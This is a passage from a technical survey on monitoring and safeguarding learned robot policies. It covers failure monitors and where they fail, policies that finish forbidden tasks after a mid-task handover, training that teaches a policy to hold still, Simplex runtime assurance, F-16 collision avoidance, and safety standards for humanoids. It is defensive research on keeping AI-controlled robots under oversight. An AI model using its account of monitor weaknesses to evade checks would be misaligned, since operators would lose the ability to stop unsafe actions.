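Entropy flagged almost the same share of forbidden tasks as of rollouts in which the robot stalled and so did nothing forbidden (19 percent), so it indicated almost nothing about whether the robot was obeying. The goal probe flagged every forbidden task but also all 25 stalls, because its reading barely changes when the instruction contains a "not". Srivastava and Aqlan point out that an alarm triggered by the word itself would have done just as well.

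The goal probe was more useful when the researchers changed the instruction during a run and the monitor had to detect whether the robot followed the new one. The ordinary AUROC is a poor measure here because the outcome depended heavily on the pair of tasks. The robot followed the new instruction in all 24 rollouts for some pairs and in none for others. A table of past results for each pair, combined with the time of the change, reached an AUROC of 0.96 without observing the robot.

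The *within-pair* AUROC removes this advantage by comparing only rollouts with the same two tasks in the same order. It is the probability that a rollout in which the robot ignored the change scores higher than one in which it obeyed. The goal probe reached 0.88 and the table of past results 0.76, although the difference could be due to chance. At its alarm threshold, the goal probe flagged 88 percent of the ignored changes and 13 percent of the obeyed ones. The 10 percent limit on false alarms doesn't apply here, because the researchers calibrated the threshold on ordinary runs in which the instruction didn't change.

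A separate classifier that used only the camera image and the instruction scored 0.87. An engineer could therefore build such a monitor without access to the policy's activations. Either version can recognise only the goals it was trained on. Checking a rule about how the robot moves, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop, requires a specification monitor.

### The distance between alarm and standstill

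*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector together with a response. The monitor uses only camera images and the instruction to estimate which phase of the task the robot is in and whether something has gone wrong. An alarm triggers a recovery that the engineers defined in advance, such as retrying a grasp. In 40 trials in which two real arms packed reels, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and 13 of the 15 recoveries worked. It triggered no needless recoveries, though the true rate could still be as high as 7 percent of trials.

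Each prediction took about 0.2 seconds. That hardly matters when a robot has missed a grasp, but it matters a lot when a robot is driving towards something. With speed $v$, total delay $t$ and braking rate $a$, the distance from the event to standstill is

$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Suppose the delivery robot has an equally fast monitor, drives at 2 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². If a problem arises just after the monitor takes in its latest images, the monitor must finish that prediction and make another before it can detect the problem, which takes up to 0.4 seconds. The robot travels 0.8 m in that time and another 0.5 m while braking, for a total of 1.3 m. If the engineer requires three alarms in a row to reduce false alarms, the total rises to 2.1 m. At 1 m/s with a single alarm, the total is about 0.5 m.

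An alarm that goes off when the wheels touch the water would therefore stop the robot more than a metre into the patch. The engineer could move the alarm line 1.3 m away from the water, but the monitor would then do the job of a safety filter, only more slowly. A filter is better when the position of the hazard is known. Monitors are more useful for events that are hard to put into a motion model, such as an object slipping out of the gripper.

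A monitor can also gain time by judging an action before the robot carries it out. *ReAP* (2026) estimates the risk of each chunk of actions that π0.5 proposes. This added 14 milliseconds to the 67 the policy needed. On three real tasks, its balanced accuracy, which gives failures and successes equal weight, was 80 percent. The system only recorded its alarms in these tests, so the results don't show how many failures a response would have prevented.

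### Why switching off may be dangerous

The simplest response is to cut the power, which may be fine for a slow wheeled robot whose brakes engage automatically. But without power, a legged robot's joints go slack and it collapses, possibly down a staircase or onto a person. An arm without brakes sags under its own weight, and some grippers open or lose their grip. A pan dropped from one metre hits the floor in less than half a second, which is too fast for most second attempts at a safe response. Certified stop functions for industrial robots therefore include stops that keep the motors powered while the machine comes to rest.

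Standing still under power can also be wrong, because a robot that freezes while pressing against someone's hand keeps pressing. The right response depends on what the robot is doing, so engineers have to choose in advance a backup policy for each phase of the task: brake, hold, put the object down, back away, or step into a stable stance.

### Teaching a policy to stop halfway

In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a robot has to abandon a forbidden task it has already begun. They let the original policy, a version of OpenVLA, start the task in simulation. Then they handed control to a policy trained not to do that task, either shortly after the gripper first closed or about halfway between that point and the task's completion.

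Many of these policies avoided the task when they controlled the robot from the start, but completed it after a handover. One policy, which had learned to return the arm to its home position, never switched on the stove from a normal start but did so in 97.5 percent of early handovers and all later ones. Its training examples for the stove all ended before the gripper touched the knob. The same policy usually left a forbidden bottle task unfinished, but doing so led to a physical incident, such as a dropped bottle, in 65 percent of the later handovers.

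Liu and colleagues propose SAFI, which takes complete demonstrations of the forbidden task and replaces each recorded action with a target of keeping the arm still and leaving the gripper as it is. The policy trains on these examples together with ordinary demonstrations of the permitted tasks. The table gives averages over three groups of tasks.

| Training | Forbidden task completed after handover | Physical incidents after handover | Success on permitted tasks |
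|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 99.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| Move away from the forbidden demonstrations (gradient ascent) | 12.2% | 16.3% | 0% |
| Make the forbidden actions less likely (NPO-RT) | 31.9% | 19.9% | 95.9% |
| Return to the home position | 11.6% | 4.1% | 87.8% |
| Hold still (SAFI) | 1.3% | 0% | 94.6% |

Most of the original policy's incidents were drops in runs that ended with the item touching its intended basket. The other policies' incidents are more worrying because many happened in runs where the robot did not complete the task.

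The examples from the middle of the task were essential. When Liu and colleagues used only examples from before the gripper first closed, the policy still refused the task from a normal start but completed it in 99 to 100 percent of handovers. Spreading the same number of examples over the whole demonstration reduced the completion rate after handover to 0.6 percent. A test that always starts from the beginning of the task would have missed this difference.

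The learned hold was not perfectly stable. In one group of tasks, doubling the observation time from 220 to 440 steps raised the completion rate from 6.9 to 9.4 percent. All of these completions came from a single task, in which the gripper was still touching the bowl at the end of only a third of runs. The object moved less under a scripted command to hold still, by 0.6 to 2.4 cm on average, compared with 1.5 to 4.8 cm under SAFI. The comparison favours the script, because the researchers only used tasks in which it worked. Still, when an outside monitor triggers the stop, a scripted hold is simpler and easier to verify. SAFI is more useful as a second layer of protection when no alarm goes off, although each new prohibition requires further training.

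Liu and colleagues tested one model with one training seed, only in simulation. They note that holding is the wrong response when an object is unstable or the robot is already in contact with something. A robot pouring hot water, for example, first has to tilt the kettle back.

### After the stop

Once the robot is safe, the next step is to decide whether it may continue. *RoboBRIDGE* (2026) uses two stages to save time. A fast check runs throughout the task and halts the robot when it detects a failure with high confidence. A slower model runs only after a halt, to identify the cause and choose a recovery. Podolinsky and colleagues' detector also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress, which can help in choosing the recovery.

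Detection and recovery can fail separately. In one run logged in *RoboMATCH* (2026), no monitor condition covered the displacement of a box. In another, the system stopped in response to an alarm but then chose a poor recovery. A recovery is a new movement in a situation that has already gone wrong, so it should pass through the same shield or safety filter as any other action. If the cause of the alarm is unclear and the robot's current position is safe, the robot should stay where it is.

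## What do deployed robots and safety standards require?

Before a company runs a learned policy near people, it has to show that the robot is safe enough, and testing alone is rarely sufficient. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" only if it happens at most about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95 percent confidence would take about three billion failure-free hours of testing. A thousand robots running day and night would need about 340 years, and retraining the network would restart the count. Engineers therefore leave the network unverified and base the safety argument on other components.

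### The Simplex architecture

*Runtime assurance* means checking and, if necessary, overriding an unverified controller while it runs. A common form is the Simplex architecture, which has these parts:

- A primary controller does the task. It can be a neural network or a human pilot, and nobody has to verify it.
- A backup policy does little except keep the system safe, so it is simple enough to verify.
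- A monitor checks whether the system is about to leave the safe set, and a switch hands control to the backup policy if it is.

The safety argument is the same as for a safety filter with a backup policy. The switch allows an action only if it keeps the robot in the safe set. Otherwise, the verified backup policy takes over and keeps the robot there. The argument assumes nothing about the primary controller, so developers can retrain the network without repeating the verification. But the argument fails if there is an error in the monitor, the switch or the backup policy.

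Even the backup policy can be an unverified network if the monitor simulates each recovery in advance, as some safety filters do.

The primary controller still matters, because no real monitor is perfect. Suppose the protective parts fail at random on one dangerous request in a million. A policy that makes one dangerous request an hour then causes harm about once in a million hours, while a policy that makes one every second causes harm about every 12 days. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

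Separate backup policies can conflict, just as two rules in a safety filter can. Hobbs and colleagues describe a drone that is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted area. One existing design handles the most critical danger first, so the drone avoids the ground and may cross the boundary.

### A record from fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16s since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) treats the pilot as the unverified primary controller. The system predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. When the predicted path reaches the safety buffer above the terrain, the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

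In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground, while the instructor was still calling him over the radio.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory, in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits its collision avoidance system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Before that, testers had recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If the pull-ups were independent trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 560 pull-ups, at 95 percent confidence. The saves in service therefore add important evidence, though they don't include a count of failures.

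Preventing collisions ranked third among the system's top-level requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded from the results that a recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not count as a nuisance. The system also stays inactive during landing, aerial refuelling, very slow flight and failures of the subsystems it relies on.

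The aircraft's record supports the architecture, but it is weaker evidence for learned robots because the aircraft has a stored map of ground that doesn't move, and one manoeuvre works almost everywhere. A delivery robot works in aisles with people and forklifts that aren't on any stored map.

### Functional safety

Factories use a similar division of labour. *Functional safety* is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a protective system working when needed. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into detection, evaluation and reaction. In a typical *protective stop*, a light curtain detects that someone has reached through its beams, a safety controller evaluates the signal, and two switches called contactors cut the power.

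A *safety-rated* sensor or controller has a known rate of dangerous failures and usually includes redundancy and self-checks. The standard ISO 13849-1 combines such figures for the whole chain into a *performance level* from a to e. Level e, the strictest, requires fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens emergency stop that reaches it:

| Part of the chain | Dangerous failures per billion hours |
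|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 |
| Evaluation | 5.0 |
| Reaction (two contactors) | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.4 |

These rates cover faults such as a sticking contactor, but not a neural network mistaking a person for a pallet while running exactly as programmed.

Robot standards also allow *speed and separation monitoring*, in which the robot slows down as a person approaches, because stopping whenever anyone comes near would make a shared workspace useless. Suppose the delivery robot drives at 2 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², and its safety system takes 0.1 seconds to respond. A person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed used in ISO 13855, the standard on sensor placement. The robot needs 0.6 seconds to stop, including the response time. In that time the person covers 0.96 m and the robot 0.7 m, so the safety system must start responding when they are about 1.7 m apart, plus an allowance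 for sensor error. If the robot slows to 0.5 m/s, this distance falls to about 0.4 m.

Another permitted mode, *power and force limiting*, allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can press or strike. Both modes leave the policy free to choose its task and path within the limits.

### What the standards ask of learned control

| Rule | Status | What it asks of learned control |
|---|---|---|
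| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Revised in 2025 | The protective functions must work whatever the policy commands |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft | Not settled |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Outside assessment of some machine learning that performs safety functions |

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and their integration into a workplace. According to BSI, the British standards body, it does not address the risks of mobility. The standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance, and ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, does not cover industrial sites. Humanoids that walk through factories therefore have no dedicated standard.

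ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation. It covers robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to balance and could become unstable without power. It applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so home robots are out of scope. The published scope does not mention how engineers produce the controller. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a buyers' guide, reported in September that the standard had no announced publication date.

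The EU Machinery Regulation is law and will replace the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that manufacturers must get a third-party assessment for safety components that ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This rule might cover a neural network that detects people and triggers the robot's stop, but probably not a learned policy that only chooses which box to carry, provided that a conventional system stops the robot.

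The regulation does not define "self-evolving", as Cristal Standards (2025) points out, so it is unclear whether the term covers networks that learn before deployment and then stay fixed, as most networks on robots today do. A narrow reading excludes them because they no longer change, while a broad reading covers any behaviour that came from training. A manufacturer that plans to use learned person detection should settle this with an assessor early, because the answer can determine whether the machine needs outside assessment.

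AI in machinery had fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a 2026 amendment moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must write these requirements so that they apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation itself still applies from January 2027, although industry groups asked in September 2025 for a postponement of its AI and cybersecurity provisions.

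### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

In June 2026 NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, a set of hardware and software for building safety functions that use AI. The design resembles Simplex in that it keeps safety decisions separate from the large neural networks. The networks run on the main processor, while the safety decisions run on a physically separate "safety island" on the same chip, with its own power, clocks and connections.

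The company's most detailed example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own sensors mistake walls and cargo for obstacles and keep stopping it. Halos adds cameras in the building:

1. Neural networks find and track people and vehicles in the camera images.
2. A second program watches for blocked cameras, lost connections and conditions unlike the training data, such as dim light.
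3. A third combines the cameras' reports and discards any that arrive too late.
4. A small state machine on the safety island decides whether to stop the forklift, change its speed or temporarily mute its onboard safety system.

The state machine mutes the onboard system only if the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area. If a worker enters or the images degrade, the state machine switches the onboard system back on.

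Engineers can verify a small state machine, but this one acts on a neural network's output. If the cameras miss a worker while the onboard system is muted, the forklift's own sensors cannot stop it. The cameras' neural network can therefore make the robot less safe as well as safer, like a language model that can lift constraints.

What NVIDIA has specified goes well beyond what it has shown:

| Part | Specification | Evidence or status at launch |
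|---|---|---|
| Safety island | Capable of SIL 3, the counterpart of performance level e on a parallel scale | TÜV Rheinland was inspecting the hardware platform for certification readiness |
| Halos Core, the operating system | Separates AI software from safety software | Early access |
| Camera system | Detects people and controls the robot's safety modes | Open-source reference design |
| Trailer loading | Mutes and restores onboard safety | TÜV Rheinland had inspected the safety concept |

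CyberGuy's *Humanoid robots just got a workplace safety system* reported the hardware inspection. A concept inspection examines the reasoning behind a design and does not certify a finished forklift. NVIDIA's description doesn't include rates of missed people or false stops. NVIDIA's inspection lab issues certificates for the correct integration of Halos, but customers must take these to an independent agency for final certification. Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, is using Halos in its system for detecting people and is going through this process.

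### Why is a walking robot hard to certify?

The Siemens emergency stop is safety-rated because it cuts the power, but a walking humanoid falls over without power. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the *fail-passive gap*. A humanoid's safe state is balanced standing, which lasts only as long as the balancing policy keeps working.

A small work cell built for a Unitree G1 shows where the gap is. A certified light curtain and safety controller detect an intrusion and send a stop command by radio. Established methods can evaluate everything up to that point. The robot's ordinary onboard computer then receives the command, and the walking policy has to bring the robot to a standstill. Nobody has established a dangerous failure rate for this last part, so the whole chain has no performance level.

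Stopping a walking robot is also harder than braking a cart. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step first, and stopping too abruptly can knock it over. Ding and colleagues measured stopping times of 0.3 to 1.0 seconds.

These times determine how far away the light curtain has to be. ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance as

$$S = K\,T + C,$$

where $K$ is the person's approach speed, $T$ is the total time to stop and $C$ allows for how far a hand can reach before the curtain detects it. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case $T$ at about 1.1 seconds. That sum uses the usual radio delay, and the longest delay the system permits would raise it to about 1.3 seconds. With $K$ = 1.6 m/s and a curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide, $C$ is 0.13 m and $S$ is about 2.2 m. The whole cell measures only 3 by 1.5 m. The formula also assumes that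 the hazard stays in place, whereas a humanoid can walk towards the person.

In 12 trials, the researchers interrupted communication while the robot was moving. Each time, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 percent per stop, so the trials show little beyond the feasibility of the approach.

Ding and colleagues propose limiting walking speed to what the robot can recover from, physically protecting people from falls, and putting safety-rated computers on the robot. They also discuss *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), which trains a network to predict whether the robot can still stop safely and to intervene while it still can. This monitor could prevent many falls, but the network's confidence is not a certified failure rate.

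Companies are moving faster than safety standards. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) covered a new model designed to operate near workers. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages*, expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months, before suitable standards are ready. He adds that a polished demonstration doesn't show how a robot behaves in the rare situations that determine safety.

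Agility's chief executive wants to close the gap with voluntary, industry-led standards instead of binding rules, Le Fil Robotique reports. That position also suits the company's commercial interests. China's industry ministry has proposed at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, including some on safety governance, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). More standards will help only if they specify how to test a powered stop, because existing methods can't evaluate one.

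### Which cup, which person?

Certified functions cover physical safety by limiting distance, speed, force or position. Many avoidance constraints are semantic, so even a fully certified humanoid could break many of its operator's rules.

| Avoidance constraint | Certified function that could enforce it |
|---|---|
| Don't run into people | Speed and separation monitoring |
| Don't press hard against anyone | Power and force limiting |
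| Never enter aisle 3 | A fixed limit on the robot's position |
| Don't take the cup with the medicine in it | None of these |
| Don't give one resident's pills to another | None of these |

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care-home resident who asks a robot for a "nice and toasty" bath. A robot could scald that person without moving too fast or pressing too hard. Runtime assurance has a similar bias towards checking motion. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that earlier work mainly checks for collisions and feasible manoeuvres. It proposes also checking whether a high-level command keeps the vehicle out of restricted regions, which someone must still mark.

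Semantic checks are far less reliable than functional safety requires. If a robot faced one dangerous request an hour, a check would have to miss fewer than one in ten million to match the failure rate for performance level e. The vision-language judge in the HazardArena tests missed 23 percent. The comparison is rough because performance levels concern faults and the judge's misses are errors of judgement, but better hardware would not close a gap this large. NVIDIA lists ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on functional safety and AI, as still in preparation.

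For now, the most reliable option is to replace a rule about what an object is with a rule about where the robot can reach. If staff keep the medicine in a locked cabinet, or on a shelf outside the arm's permitted range, the robot doesn't have to recognise it. This works only while people put things back where they belong. Rules that depend on what an object is regardless of its location, or on who is asking, still need a learned check that nobody can currently certify.
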